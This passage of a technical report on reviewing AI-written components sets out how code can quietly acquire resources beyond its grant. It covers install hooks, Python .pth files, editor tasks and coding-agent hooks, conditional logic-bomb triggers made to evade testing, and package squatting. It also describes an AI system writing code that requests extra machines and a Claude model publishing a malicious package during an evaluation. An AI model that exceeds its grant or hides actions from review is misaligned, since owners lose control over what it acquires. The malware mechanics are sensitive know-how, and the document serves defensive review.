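The user's input still decides what runs, but only two functions are possible, and any other input stops the program with an error. The reviewer can cover every case by reading both functions, provided that no other code changes the list. `call_by_name(read_input())` could run anything, so the reviewer sends it back. If the author replaces it with `call_by_name("request_machine")`, the code passes this rule but fails the check against the grant.

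The rule would reject a lot of legitimate code. Staicu and colleagues surveyed 235,850 npm modules for calls to `eval` and to `exec`, which runs a command in the operating system's shell. About 4% of modules called `eval` directly and 3% called `exec`, so most modules would be unaffected. But in the 15,604 modules that used at least one of them, *Synode* could trace only 18,924 of 51,627 calls (36.66%) entirely to constants, so a reviewer who accepted only those calls would have refused the other 63%.

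The rule could reject more or fewer calls than this estimate suggests. The analysis looked at one function at a time, so it counted a constant from elsewhere in the module as unknown, and a more thorough analysis would accept more calls. The original analysis also ignored network requests and other ways of starting a program, which the rule would cover. npm modules are mostly libraries, written to receive values from other programs, whereas a component written for a single job probably has more of its values fixed in advance.

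Many of the refused calls would be easy to rewrite. In a sample of 50 uses of `exec`, 57% ran a single command with some arguments, so their developers could have used a safer function that takes the program's name separately. The name could then be constant while an argument, such as a file name or date, varied. That is acceptable for a chart renderer but not for a cloud provider's command-line tool, where changing an argument may order a machine. The fixed list should therefore state which programs may take variable arguments. Another 20% of the sample joined several commands together, and the researchers knew of no simple replacement for these. Across both functions, they judged that more than a fifth of the uses would be hard for developers to remove.

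Human developers were slow to make such changes. Staicu and colleagues reported 20 vulnerable modules to their maintainers, and several months later the maintainers had completely fixed only three. An AI system can revise its own component at once. Rafieian and colleagues gave a coding agent 47 places in Java applications where static analysis had lost track of a call, along with a report explaining the cause of each. The agent rewrote 30 of them (64%) so that the analyser found the call and the program still passed its tests. In one case, it replaced a reflective step with a direct one and recovered 31 missing calls. The other 17 involved functions it could not safely replace or behaviour that was settled only when the program ran. For calls like these, the owner has to grant an exception, do without the feature, or check the value when it arrives, as *Synode* does.

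The rule also works only if the reviewer can find every call it applies to. In JavaScript and Python, a program can reach `eval` through a computed name or store it in a variable under another name, so searching for the word is not enough. A complete check has to restrict the language features that make this possible. Even when a command is constant and on the approved list, such as "build the report package", the steps it carries out may be in a configuration file that the reviewer has not opened.

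## Configuration files, build steps and install hooks that run code

Some files that look like data contain commands, and other programs run those commands as part of their normal work. A configuration file may hold a name, a version number and, a few lines further down, some text that a development tool passes to the operating system. Suppose the report builder comes with this `package.json`, the file that describes a JavaScript package to npm's installer:

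```
{
  "name": "report-builder",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "scripts": { "postinstall": "node prepare.js" }
}
```

The `scripts` line is an install hook. When somebody installs the report builder, npm starts `prepare.js`. If that file calls `request_machine()`, the component rents a second machine before its main program starts. The main program need not mention `prepare.js`, so someone who reads only that program cannot find the call.

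### How npm runs an install hook

Until npm changed its defaults in July 2026, an installation went as follows. The details of the hooks come from npm's *scripts* documentation.

1. A person, an agent or a build server runs `npm install` in a project folder.
2. npm reads the project's list of required packages, then the lists that belong to those packages, and so on until it has found everything. Packages that arrive only because another package needs them are transitive dependencies, and often nobody on the project has heard of them.
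3. npm downloads the packages and unpacks them into a folder inside the project.
4. It looks in each package's own `package.json` for scripts with the names `preinstall`, `install` and `postinstall`, and runs them in that order.
5. To run a script, npm passes the line of text to the system's shell, which is `/bin/sh` on Linux and macOS and `cmd.exe` on Windows. The line can start any executable file, not only JavaScript.
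6. The script runs with the privileges of the account that started the installation. If that account is root, the administrator, npm switches to the account that owns the working folder.

The script's privileges matter most for resource acquisition, because it can read whatever the account running it can read. That may include saved cloud credentials on a developer's laptop and publishing keys on a build server. No step checks the script against what it has been authorized to do.

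A package can also run code during installation without declaring an install script. If it contains `binding.gyp`, a file of compiler settings, and has no `install` or `preinstall` script, npm starts a build tool that reads the file and can run commands from it. Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, reports that attackers have used such files, and that scanners which check only the script fields missed them.

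According to Gooding, nearly all the worms and credential stealers on the npm registry between late 2025 and July 2026 ran during installation.

### The keyv release of August 2026

keyv is a small library for storing values under keys, and npm recorded about 620 million downloads of it in the month before the attack. On August 4, 2026, attackers who had gained control of its release process published version 6.0.0. For Snyk's *Inside the keyv npm Compromise* (2026), the security company's researchers compared every file in that version with the release candidate before it and found three differences. `package.json` had gained a `preinstall` hook, and there were two new files, a loader of about 30 kilobytes and a payload of about 728 kilobytes. The library's working code was identical, byte for byte.

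A reviewer who compared only the library code would have found no change and concluded that the release was safe. Comparing the versions of `package.json` shows the hook in a single added line. Snyk did not decrypt the payload itself, and a reviewer would not have needed to, because a storage library has no reason to run a disguised program during installation.

*Shai-Hulud strikes again* (Elastic Security Labs, 2026) reports that the payload searched for over 300 credential patterns, including those for cloud providers, GitHub and AI services. When it found an npm token with the right permissions, it published infected versions of every package it could access with that token, and used them to obtain more credentials. More than 400 packages soon contained the payload.

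The attackers also added a test to keyv that ran the loader, then removed the test before publishing the release. Anyone who ran the project's tests in between would have started the malware without installing the published package.

### Other files that start programs

npm is only one of many tools that take commands from files. The last column of this table is an estimate, since incident reports rarely record which files a reviewer opened.

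| File | What starts its commands | Privileges | Do reviewers usually open it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm install hooks and `binding.gyp` | Installing the package | The account that runs the installer | In the project itself, yes; in dependencies, rarely |
| Python build code, such as `setup.py` | Installing a package from source | The account that runs the installer | In dependencies, rarely |
| Python `.pth` files | Every start of Python in that environment | The account that starts Python | Almost never |
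| Makefiles, build scripts and test settings | A build or test command | The developer or the build server | When a change touches the build |
| Continuous-integration workflows | A code change, a schedule or a manual request | The build server, with any secrets the workflow receives | Usually, when someone proposes a change to them |
| Editor tasks | Opening a folder, if the user allows it | The developer | Rarely |
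| Coding-agent hooks and tool settings | Starting a session or a tool | The account that runs the agent | Rarely |

### Python's set-up and start-up files

When pip, the standard Python installer, installs a package from source code, it runs the package's build code, traditionally a file called `setup.py`. When it installs a ready-built package, known as a wheel, it copies the files into place and runs none of the package's code. Accepting only wheels therefore prevents packages from running code during installation, but a wheel can still install a file that Python runs later.

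In March 2026, version 1.82.8 of LiteLLM, a library that gives programs a common way to call different language models, contained malware in a `.pth` file (FutureSearch, 2026). Python reads `.pth` files each time it starts. They normally list folders where Python should look for code, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with `import`. The malware therefore ran whenever any Python program started in the same environment, even one that never used LiteLLM.

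FutureSearch noticed the malware because a mistake in it crashed the machine. The file started a second Python process, which read the same file and started another, and so on until the crash. Without the mistake, the malware might have gone unnoticed for longer. The package had arrived as a transitive dependency of a plugin in the code editor Cursor, so nobody had chosen to install it.

The version before it, 1.82.7, contained the same credential stealer in an ordinary module. Willison (2026) notes in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that this copy ran only when a program imported the module. The copy in 1.82.8 ran the next time Python started. Strictly speaking, then, neither ran on install, although PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the malware that way, and a ban on install scripts would not have stopped either version. A scanner can still easily find the method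 used in 1.82.8, because it only has to look for `.pth` files, which few packages need.

### Build files and continuous-integration workflows

Build files exist to run commands, so reviewers at least know what to look for. A Makefile lists the commands for building a program, and Rust packages can include a program called `build.rs` that runs before the rest of the package is compiled. If a step in the report builder's Makefile runs `prepare.js`, typing `make` rents the second machine just as the install hook did. Test settings deserve the same attention, as the extra test in keyv shows.

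Continuous integration is the practice of building and testing each change on a server. A workflow file lists the events that trigger this process and the commands the server then runs. These files are particularly sensitive because the server often holds secrets that no single developer has, such as the key for publishing a new release.

Reading the workflow file may not be enough, because its commands can operate on code that the reviewer has not seen. Snyk's *Malicious release of elementary-data PyPI package steals cloud credentials from data engineers* describes a case from April 2026. The project's release workflow built whatever version its input specified. The attacker used it to build a malicious commit outside the project's main branch, so anyone watching that branch saw nothing new. The legitimate workflow then published the result to PyPI, and an infected container image followed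 four minutes later. A reviewer could have seen in the workflow file that the version was an open input and asked who could set it.

GitHub has since made some of these mistakes harder. In June 2026 it changed its standard step for fetching code. The step now refuses code from outsiders' copies of a project under the event types attackers most often exploit, unless the owner opts out. GitHub also let organisations restrict who can start workflows and which events can trigger them. These controls apply to GitHub's own service, so owners who use another service have to check its rules separately.

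### Editor tasks and coding-agent hooks

Besides attacking through installation, the keyv attackers added five files to the project's source repository, in the settings folders of the editor VS Code and the coding agent Claude Code. These files started the same malware through a VS Code task, which can run when somebody opens the project folder, and a Claude Code hook, which can run when a session starts.

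WorkOS's *The npm worm that installs itself into your coding agent* (2026) prints the two settings files, one for Claude Code and one for VS Code. Each is only a few lines long and starts a script in the other tool's folder, so someone who read the Claude Code settings and then checked only the Claude Code folder would have read the wrong script. The VS Code task was labelled "Environment Setup", which would look ordinary in most projects. According to Elastic Security Labs, when the malware obtained a suitable GitHub token, it added such files to up to 50 branches of every repository it could reach.

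Sources differ on whether opening a cloned folder is enough to run code from these files. SANS Internet Storm Center warns that the loader runs as soon as someone opens the folder, while Snyk treats opening it as exposure, not as proof that anything ran. Snyk's reading is better supported, at least for VS Code. WorkOS explains that the editor keeps automatic tasks off until the user allows them for that workspace, and never runs them in a workspace the user has marked as untrusted. But a developer who has already allowed tasks in a familiar repository may see no new prompt when a malicious task is added.

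OpenSourceMalware's *Mini Shai-Hulud weaponizes tasks.json files* describes an earlier campaign that used editor tasks and reached more than 1,900 public repositories, and a worm that copied the method and added a Claude Code hook. In the 2025 attack on the build system Nx, a `postinstall` script looked for AI tools on the developer's machine and used their permissions to search for secrets, according to OpenSourceMalware's *How malware abuses npm lifecycle scripts and VS Code tasks*.

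An agent's tool settings can also start programs. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and their settings can specify a command for starting each local tool server. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* describes an entry in the official MCP registry whose Python package was clean. The malicious instructions were in VS Code and Claude Code settings files in the linked source repository, so a scan of the package alone would have missed them.

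All of this can happen without an attacker. An AI system that writes a component may add a session hook to install missing packages, or an editor task to start a local server, because developers do the same. If that server keeps running after the job's hour ends, the component has acquired a lasting process through a settings file.

Reviewers can also start the code by accident. SANS Internet Storm Center mentions a security engineer who clones the repository to investigate, and an AI coding agent that opens the folder to look around. In a separate incident, a Claude model published a malicious package to PyPI during one of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic Incident*, reports that 15 real systems ran it within an hour, including a security company's malware scanner. Installing a package or opening its folder in a fully configured editor can run its code,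 so neither counts as static review. Static review should therefore start with a plain file viewer or an isolated machine that holds no credentials.

### What pnpm 10 and npm 12 changed

The two main JavaScript installers no longer run dependency install scripts by default. pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer, made this change in January 2025. According to the release notes quoted in *pnpm 10.0.0 Blocks Lifecycle Scripts by Default* (Gooding, 2025), a dependency's scripts run only if the project lists that dependency as allowed to run them.

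npm followed in July 2026. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announces that npm 12 no longer runs `preinstall`, `install` or `postinstall` scripts from dependencies without explicit permission. GitHub, which owns npm, had described these scripts as the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem", a phrase quoted in The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026).

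The new default also covers the builds that `binding.gyp` starts. By default, npm 12 also refuses packages directly from a Git repository or a web address instead of the registry. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) gives a reason for the Git rule, which is that a package from Git could include a settings file, `.npmrc`, that replaces the program npm uses to run Git. Code could then run during installation even if the user had told npm to ignore all scripts.

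npm 12 would have blocked the keyv install hook. The earlier keyv releases that Snyk checked had no install hook, so projects had no reason to have approved one. But npm 12 was less than a month old when the attack began, and it does nothing about the VS Code and Claude Code files.

By default, npm 12 skips an unapproved script, prints a warning and completes the installation. Some packages then fail later because the skipped script would have compiled or downloaded a part they need. For example, the image library sharp and the browser-testing tool Playwright both require approval. Many projects will therefore have to approve some scripts, which can then still run code during installation.

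npm ties each approval to the version the user has installed, unless the user chooses to approve the package by name. An approval by name lets any future version run its script, including one that an attacker publishes. ApostropheCMS's *npm v12 install scripts* guide still calls this usually the practical choice for packages that a project keeps updating, because approval for an exact version lapses with every update. A single command can also approve everything that is waiting. Gooding notes that npm's list of pending approvals shows the command each script runs, but not whether the script contacts the network or reads credentials. Somebody who approves `node prepare.js` from that list has learned almost nothing about it.

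The new default applies only to dependencies. If someone runs `npm install` in the report builder's own project, npm still runs the report builder's `postinstall` script. The approvals for dependencies are in the project's `package.json`, so an AI system that writes that file can also write the approvals. A reviewer should treat approvals in a generated `package.json` as requests, and a person or a separate system should decide on them.

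Commands that fetch and run a package in one step need separate checks. As of version 10.2, pnpm allows a package run this way to execute its own `postinstall` script by default, although its dependencies still need permission. This default is reasonable when a person has just typed the package's name, but less so when an agent has chosen the package.

Malware can also skip install hooks and run when a program loads it. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a package with millions of recorded downloads that did this two months after npm 12 came out. No installer setting can prevent this, because people install a library to run its code. The new default still gives a reviewer or scanner time to examine the files between installation and first use.

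### Checking every file that can start a program

Static review can close most of this pathway, because toolmakers document where their tools look for commands. A reviewer can list every tool that will handle the component, from the first download to the end of the run, and write down which files each tool takes commands from. The check then has two steps:

1. Search the component and all its dependencies for the files on the list.
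2. Compare each command in them with the grant. If a command starts a script, follow it to the actual file and read that file as part of the program.

Rice's theorem does not prevent a scanner from finding every `preinstall` line, because the check depends only on a package's text. A scanner can check hundreds of dependencies in seconds, and Snyk published a search of this kind that looks for the keyv hook by reading each `package.json` without running anything. Determining what the script does is harder, because it may build its commands at run time or contain unreadable code. The reviewer can refuse such scripts, as with any other call that nobody can resolve.

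The list must include files whose presence alone causes a program to run. One example is `binding.gyp`. Another is `server.js`, which npm runs on `npm start` if the package has no start script. Searching `package.json` for suspicious commands would find neither file.

The list also grows with every tool. Pillar Security's *Your Agents Answer to Hades* describes a malicious commit of six files, five of which only launched the sixth, one each for Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor, VS Code and npm. A reviewer whose list included only npm would have found one of the five. The Cursor file was a written instruction for the agent to run the script, so a search for commands in settings files might have missed it. Development containers add their own start-up commands, and a new version of a tool may add a hook that is not yet on the list.

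For generated components, it is safer to list the allowed files and reject everything else. The report builder needs its code, a short `package.json` and perhaps a page of instructions. It doesn't need editor tasks, session hooks or a workflow file, so a reviewer can reject these without working out what they do, and the AI system can produce a version without them. This doesn't work as well for dependencies, whose authors include build and test files for their own reasons. For these, an owner can turn hooks off wherever the tool allows and review the exceptions. According to WorkOS, Claude Code has a setting that lets a company's administrators block every hook they did not supply.

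A component that passes this check can still write one of these files while it runs. If the report builder adds a session hook to the user's home folder, the next agent session will run the hook's command, perhaps days after the grant has ended. Reviewers of the main program should treat any line that writes to a listed file as one that starts a program.

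## Delayed and conditional triggers

A reviewer can open every file that starts a program and still not know when a particular line will run. Suppose the report builder contains these four lines:

```
if is_month_end(): request_machine()
if run_count == 500: request_machine()
if free_memory_gb() < 4: request_machine()
if queue_status() == "long": request_machine()
```

An AI system might write any of these four lines in good faith. Month-end reports cover more data, the archive might be due for a rebuild on the 500th run, and low memory or a long queue is a normal reason to want another machine. All four lines still exceed the grant, which covers one machine. The component requests nothing if somebody tests it on the 12th of the month, on a new machine with plenty of memory and an empty queue.

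Each `if` is a trigger. When the code behind a trigger is malicious, security researchers call the combination a logic bomb.

### What triggers depend on

| Trigger | What a reader of the code sees | Ordinary code that looks similar | What a test run shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date or elapsed time | A comparison with the clock | Trial-licence checks, retries with a time limit | Nothing until the date arrives or the delay ends |
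| Number of runs | A stored counter and a comparison | Periodic clean-up | Nothing until the count is high enough |
| Properties of the machine | A check of memory, operating system or installed programs | Compatibility checks | The same branch every time on the same machine |
| Outside data | A comparison with a file, message or server's reply | Feature flags, remote settings | Nothing unless the tester supplies the right data |

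Pandya (2025), in *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads*, describes date triggers in packages for Microsoft's .NET platform. One database package becomes active on August 8, 2027, and others on November 29, 2028. The harmful code is about 20 lines among thousands that work as advertised, and developers had downloaded the nine packages 9,488 times. These packages crash the programs that use them and do not acquire resources, but a date trigger could also delay code that requests machines.

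A tester can set the clock forward, but no single date would have set off all nine, because one of them, Sharp7Extend, causes crashes only until June 6, 2028. After a random delay of 30 to 90 minutes, Sharp7Extend also makes most commands to industrial equipment fail silently, so a ten-minute test would have missed those failures on any date.

A component that counts its runs has to store the count between runs, so a reader can look for the file or database entry that holds it. Testers often rebuild the test machine before each run, which resets the count to zero. A component set to act on its 500th run will then never do so in testing, however often they repeat the test.

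Malicious code can check the machine it runs on to tell a test machine from a real one. In *PyFEX*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe PyLocky, a ransomware program that sleeps for 9,999 seconds, nearly three hours, if the machine has less than 4 GB of memory. Test machines often have little memory because it is cheaper to run many small ones. *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (2025) points out that attackers also limit code to certain operating systems because it would fail on others, so a machine check is not always meant to avoid detection.

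When a trigger depends on outside data, someone reading the code can see the comparison but not the value that will arrive. SafeDep's *Why Does an npm Math Library Need an Encrypted Loader?* (2026) describes npm packages in which a maths solver leads to encrypted code. A particular matrix unlocks the code, which gives an attacker remote access. Someone who tested the solver on ordinary matrices would have found nothing wrong.

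### How many test runs are enough

Some triggers also involve chance. Once its date has passed, each of the database packages in Pandya's report crashes its host on about one query in five. If a trigger fires with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the probability that *n* runs all miss it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a trigger fires on each run with probability *p* = 0.2, a tester needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it fire. For *p* = 0.001, there is a 74% chance that it won't fire in 300 runs, and the tester needs about 3,000. When *p* is small, the number needed is about 3/*p*. With 95% confidence, 300 clean runs rule out only triggers that fire on more than about 1% of runs. If the component then runs a thousand times a day, a one-in-a-thousand trigger fires about once a day.

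The formula does not help with a date trigger, because *p* is zero before the date and no number of runs will reveal the trigger. The same is true of a memory check on a test machine that has enough memory. Ten thousand runs on one machine in one afternoon test only one date and one amount of memory.

Varying the test conditions helps only if the tester chooses the right ones. *JSForce* (2017) examined 10,975 samples that an existing JavaScript analyser had missed despite running each script several times under different configurations. The researchers found that this approach was usually ineffective. Their own tool followed at least two paths through 98.33% of the scripts, so the harmful code may well have been on a path that the analyser never took.

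Testing is the usual remedy for code that is hard to read, but triggers make it less effective. If a report builder assembles a command as it runs, a test can normally reveal the finished command. But if the command is behind a date check, the program won't assemble it during a test unless the test satisfies that check.

A plain call behind a trigger is easier to catch by reading the code than by testing it. The report builder's grant never allows a second machine, so the reviewer can reject the call without considering the `if`. The condition matters when the grant is conditional, for instance when the owner allows a second machine only at month-end. It also matters when the guarded line runs a general-purpose command whose effect is unclear.

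### Searching for suspicious conditions

Most tools for finding logic bombs have no statement of what the code is authorized to do, so they judge whether a condition looks suspicious. *TriggerScope*, by Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues, presents such a tool for Android apps and gives the example of a navigation app for soldiers that, after a fixed date, requests a long route from its server instead of the shortest one. The app needs no unusual permission and sends location data exactly as described, so a scanner that looks for forbidden operations finds nothing.

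TriggerScope first works out what each condition compares, such as the current time with a fixed date. It then finds the code the condition controls, and raises an alarm if the condition is narrow and the code performs any operation from a list of sensitive operations. It covers conditions on time, location and text messages. Fratantonio and colleagues reported a false-positive rate of 0.38% on 9,582 benign apps and detected every app in their malicious set, though that set was small.

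In *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps* (2021), Samhi and Bartel could not obtain the tool, so they rebuilt it from its description. Their version flagged 3,099 of 11,338 benign apps, or 27.3%. But it finished analysing only 7,297 of those apps, so the true rate is higher, at 42%. In a larger run on 508,122 apps, it flagged 99,651, with an estimated false-positive rate between 17.2% and 24.6%. About 98% of the triggers found in that run were time-related.

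The original figures could still be correct despite the gap, since the original list of benign apps had been lost and the two tools may have used different lists of sensitive operations. The rebuilt version also found the same logic bombs in the three malicious apps that the original researchers shared. But the replication shows how much the result depends on details that the original description left out.

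Many of the false alarms came from ordinary code. One app compared the date with the number 15 to see whether a trial period had ended. A payment-card library kept trying to open the camera until a time limit passed. A malicious app in the same study also used a time comparison, to send information about the phone to an attacker's server after ten days, and the comparison alone does not distinguish it from the trial check.

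The list of sensitive operations was also very broad, with 12,755 entries. The entry that appeared most often in the alarms puts text on the screen. When Samhi and Bartel removed entries at random, they had to delete more than 90% of the list to lower the false-positive rate to the original 0.38%. At that point the tool missed between 70% and 95% of malicious apps. Even with the full list, it missed 45.7%.

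The tool was more useful for finding the harmful part of an app that someone already suspected. When Samhi and Bartel examined 200 apps by hand, its output let them locate malicious code in under two minutes on average.

Knowing what an app is for helps identify logic bombs. For example, a location check that is normal in a navigation app would be odd in a calculator. In *Improving Logic Bomb Identification in Android Apps via Context-Aware Anomaly Detection*, Alecci, Samhi and colleagues grouped similar apps and looked for conditions that were unusual within each group. The share of flagged cases that were real logic bombs rose from 29.7% to 58.8%. The 29.7% comes from apps that antivirus tools had already marked as malware, so it would probably be lower among ordinary apps.

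Their work also shows how much a search limited to time, location and text messages can miss. In malicious apps, the most common suspicious triggers they found in the developers' own code depended on database contents (785 cases) and replies from the internet (715). A replica of TriggerScope found only 2 of the 30 logic bombs they had confirmed by hand in one sample.

A reviewer of generated code has a better starting point than either tool, because the report builder's grant describes what this particular component may do rather than what similar programs usually do. The list of sensitive operations can also be short, since it can leave out operations that acquire nothing, such as displaying text.

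### Working out what sets off a trigger

Symbolic execution can find inputs that make a trigger fire. It runs the program with symbols in place of unknown values and records the conditions along each path. A solver then searches for values that satisfy all the conditions on the way to a particular call. For the memory check in the report builder, the solver might return 3 GB, and a tester could confirm the result on a machine of that size. Samhi and Bartel describe an early tool of this kind, MineSweeper, which found triggers in four real programs in less than 30 minutes each. An analyst still had to decide whether the behaviour was malicious.

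A related method can sometimes prove that no trigger exists. *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) applies it to industrial controllers, which repeat a short cycle of reading inputs, computing and setting outputs. An engineer states a rule, such as that two pieces of equipment must never run together, and the checker searches for a sequence of inputs and cycles that breaks it. Any sequence it finds shows how to set off the bomb.

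If the checker finds no such sequence, it attempts a proof by *k*-induction. It tries to show that the rule holds for the first *k* cycles, and that whenever the rule has held for *k* cycles in a row, it also holds in the next. If it succeeds, the rule holds in every cycle, so the proof also rules out a bomb that would go off after ten thousand cycles.

The method found all 30 logic bombs in a public dataset. On a second set, it found 149 of 150 with no false alarms. When a later version of that set added bombs with harder arithmetic, detection fell to 49% because the solver ran out of time. The checker also needs all the code. Earlier tools left out the blocks that contained the bombs, so they couldn't distinguish harmful programs from harmless ones.

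The checker finds only bombs that break a stated rule or never finish running. That restriction matters less for resource acquisition, because the grant already supplies the rule. The bigger obstacle is modeling the files, network and outside packages that the report builder uses, whereas a controller program is small and has a fixed cycle. Because of the halting problem, no method of this kind can give a correct answer for every program.

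### Forcing every branch to run

Forced execution takes a more direct approach. It runs the code behind a condition whether or not the condition holds, so the tester does not need to know what would satisfy it. PyFEX, the system that Wang and colleagues published in June 2026, does this for Python from inside a modified interpreter:

1. At each condition, PyFEX copies the running program. One copy takes the branch that the real values select, and the other takes the opposite branch. PyFEX treats loops, error handlers and code that the program creates as it runs in the same way.
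2. Forced branches often crash, for example because a server they need is offline. PyFEX then supplies a stand-in value that accepts any operation and keeps a record of where it came from.
3. Copies multiply quickly. Three checks in a row with three outcomes each produce 27 paths. PyFEX merges the copies at the first point that all the branches must reach, and keeps the record of what each one did.
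4. PyFEX then calls every function that has not yet run, with stand-in values as arguments.
5. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the record of calls and decides whether the package is malicious.

Forced execution of the four lines at the start of this section would record a machine request behind each condition, whatever the day of the month. A reviewer could compare that record directly with the grant, without needing the language model's verdict. Because forced execution runs the code, it should be done on an isolated machine with no credentials.

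Wang and colleagues tested the complete detector on 2,961 malicious packages and an equal number of popular benign ones. It achieved 99.1% precision and 99.9% recall. A conventional sandbox that ran each package along its natural path, with a language model judging the results, was about 50% accurate, no better than guessing. This is probably because 59% of the malicious packages either checked their surroundings before acting or had their harmful code in functions that installation does not call.

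Those scores probably overstate PyFEX's performance somewhat. The researchers reviewed cases where PyFEX disagreed with the dataset's labels and removed 112 packages that turned out to be benign. The dataset's maintainers confirmed the corrections, but this kind of review mainly finds labelling errors that lower the tool's scores. Popular packages may also be easier to recognise as benign than the obscure ones that make up much of a registry.

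The results on new packages are more convincing. Over 90 days from August 2025, PyFEX scanned 50,427 packages from PyPI's daily feed and flagged 222, of which 212 were malicious and previously unknown. In eight of the ten false alarms, the language model's written reasoning was correct but its final answer contradicted it. PyFEX also recorded the behaviour of some packages that PyPI later removed, including tools that test large numbers of account names, but the language model did not classify them as malicious.

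Merging makes PyFEX practical by cutting the average number of processes per package from 955 to 44. The 955 figure excludes 73 packages that would each have needed more than 100,000 processes without merging. An analysis takes about 75 seconds on average, which is acceptable before an installation. Calling unused functions added the most coverage, increasing the number of statements executed by 47%. Forcing branches added only about 20 statements, on average, to each package with evasive checks, but a harmful step can be shorter than that.

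PyFEX has several limits:

- It cannot reveal an encrypted payload if the key is missing. The npm maths packages would present the same difficulty to a similar tool for JavaScript, since the matrix that unlocks their code comes from outside. A reviewer can still refuse any component that runs code nobody can read.
- It does not follow what happens inside compiled extensions written in languages such as C, although it records the calls that Python makes to them.
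- It stops each loop after 200 passes by default, so it may miss behaviour that depends on values computed later.
- It can report behaviour that could never occur. In the earlier example where the numbers of regions and workers are always equal, forced execution would still record a machine request.

Older forced-execution tools reduce the work by forcing fewer branches. Wang and colleagues report that *FV8* (2024), a JavaScript tool, forces only conditional blocks that contain particular functions. This saves time, but the tool can miss a resource-acquiring call to a function it does not target.

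### A test ends before the component does

Wang and colleagues designed PyFEX to check programs before release, not to monitor them in use. This difference matters more for triggers than for any other pathway. A test covers the period before approval, on a machine and with data that the tester chose. The report builder may then run every day for a year, through twelve month-ends, on machines bought after the test. Agent skills can also contain dormant code that a trial on installation day may not reach.

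If a monitor runs for as long as the component does, the owner does not have to predict the trigger. The monitor can block the machine request whether it comes on the first month-end or the 500th run. Monitoring a new component only for its first week amounts to running a longer test, and a request triggered by a date in the second week would not be blocked.

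## Dependencies and content that changes after review

A component can stay exactly as the reviewer approved it and still do something new next week, because much of the code it runs belongs to other people. Suppose the report builder draws its charts with a fictional package:

```
import { draw } from "example-charts"
draw(sales)
```

Neither line requests a machine, and a reviewer reading them sees only the package's name. But importing a JavaScript package runs code from it with all the privileges of the importing program, as Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues point out in *Small World with High Risks* (2019), a study of the npm registry. If `example-charts` calls `request_machine()`, the effect is the same as if the report builder had made the call itself.

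### Names that resemble known packages

In typosquatting, an attacker registers a name close to that of a popular package and waits for somebody to mistype the popular name. An npm campaign in 2026 included `suport-color`, two letters short of the widely used `supports-color`, and three packages that imitated the coding agent Claude Code. A scanner can catch many of these by comparing each package name in a component with the names of popular packages.

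A check of dependency names should not compare them with every registered name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports about 4.2 million names on npm and about 857,000 on PyPI, so a plausible name is usually close to some real one. Of 104 non-existent package names in that study, 81 were within two single-letter changes of a registered package.

A lookalike name can also mislead a reviewer. In March 2026, an attacker added a package called `plain-crypto-js` to the dependencies of axios, a popular library for making web requests. Datadog Security Labs says the name imitates `crypto-js`, a real encryption library. The attack didn't rely on anyone mistyping a package name, but the resemblance made the extra line look ordinary.

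### Names that language models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. If an attacker registers one of these names, the next person or agent who follows the recommendation installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Churilov repeated the test on five newer models in April 2026 and initially reported rates of 4.6% to 6.1%. In November 2026, Churilov revised these to between 3.6% and 5.0% after checking each name against the live registries and removing correct import statements that had been counted as errors. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models.

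Smaller models name nonexistent packages much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters, and about 25% of the Python packages they named did not exist. The rate fell to 11.5% when the models could draw on retrieved information. Churilov did not test agents that can look up package names, and such agents may do better than the models he measured.

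Of the 2,282 package names that models invented in Churilov's data, only 25 (1.1%) had been registered about six months later. At least one contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect most of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

In the best-documented case, which ended harmlessly, agent skills told agents to run `react-codeshift`, a package that nobody had published. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces the name, a blend of the real tools jscodeshift and react-codemod, to 47 AI-written skills added to a public repository in October 2025. People copied the skills until the instruction appeared in 237 repositories. Eriksen registered the name in January 2026 and left the package empty. It then received one to four downloads on most days, which he attributes to agents following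 the instructions.

Checking that a package exists is a poor defence. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, gives the example of a model that recommends `tabula` for extracting tables from PDF files. The right package is `tabula-py`; the PyPI package named `tabula` formats text tables and had its last release in 2012. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names that small local models invented already existed on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. Churilov counts a name as invented only if the registry did not have it at the time, so his rates leave out mistakes like `tabula`. A reviewer has to confirm that the package does what the component needs and comes from the expected publisher.

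### Maintainer takeover

A correct package name does not protect users if an attacker can publish under it. According to the lead maintainer of axios, quoted in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), the attack on that package began about two weeks before the malicious release. The attacker posed as a company founder, invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace and arranged a video meeting. During the meeting, a message appeared saying that some software was out of date. The maintainer installed the supposed update, which gave the attacker control of the computer and access to the maintainer's npm credentials.

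The attacker published a malicious version of axios, 1.14.1, at 00:21 UTC on March 31, 2026, and another, 0.30.4, about 40 minutes later. When users reported the problem on GitHub, the attacker used the maintainer's account to delete their reports. npm removed both versions at 03:15. axios had over 100 million downloads a week, and 174,000 other npm packages depended on it.

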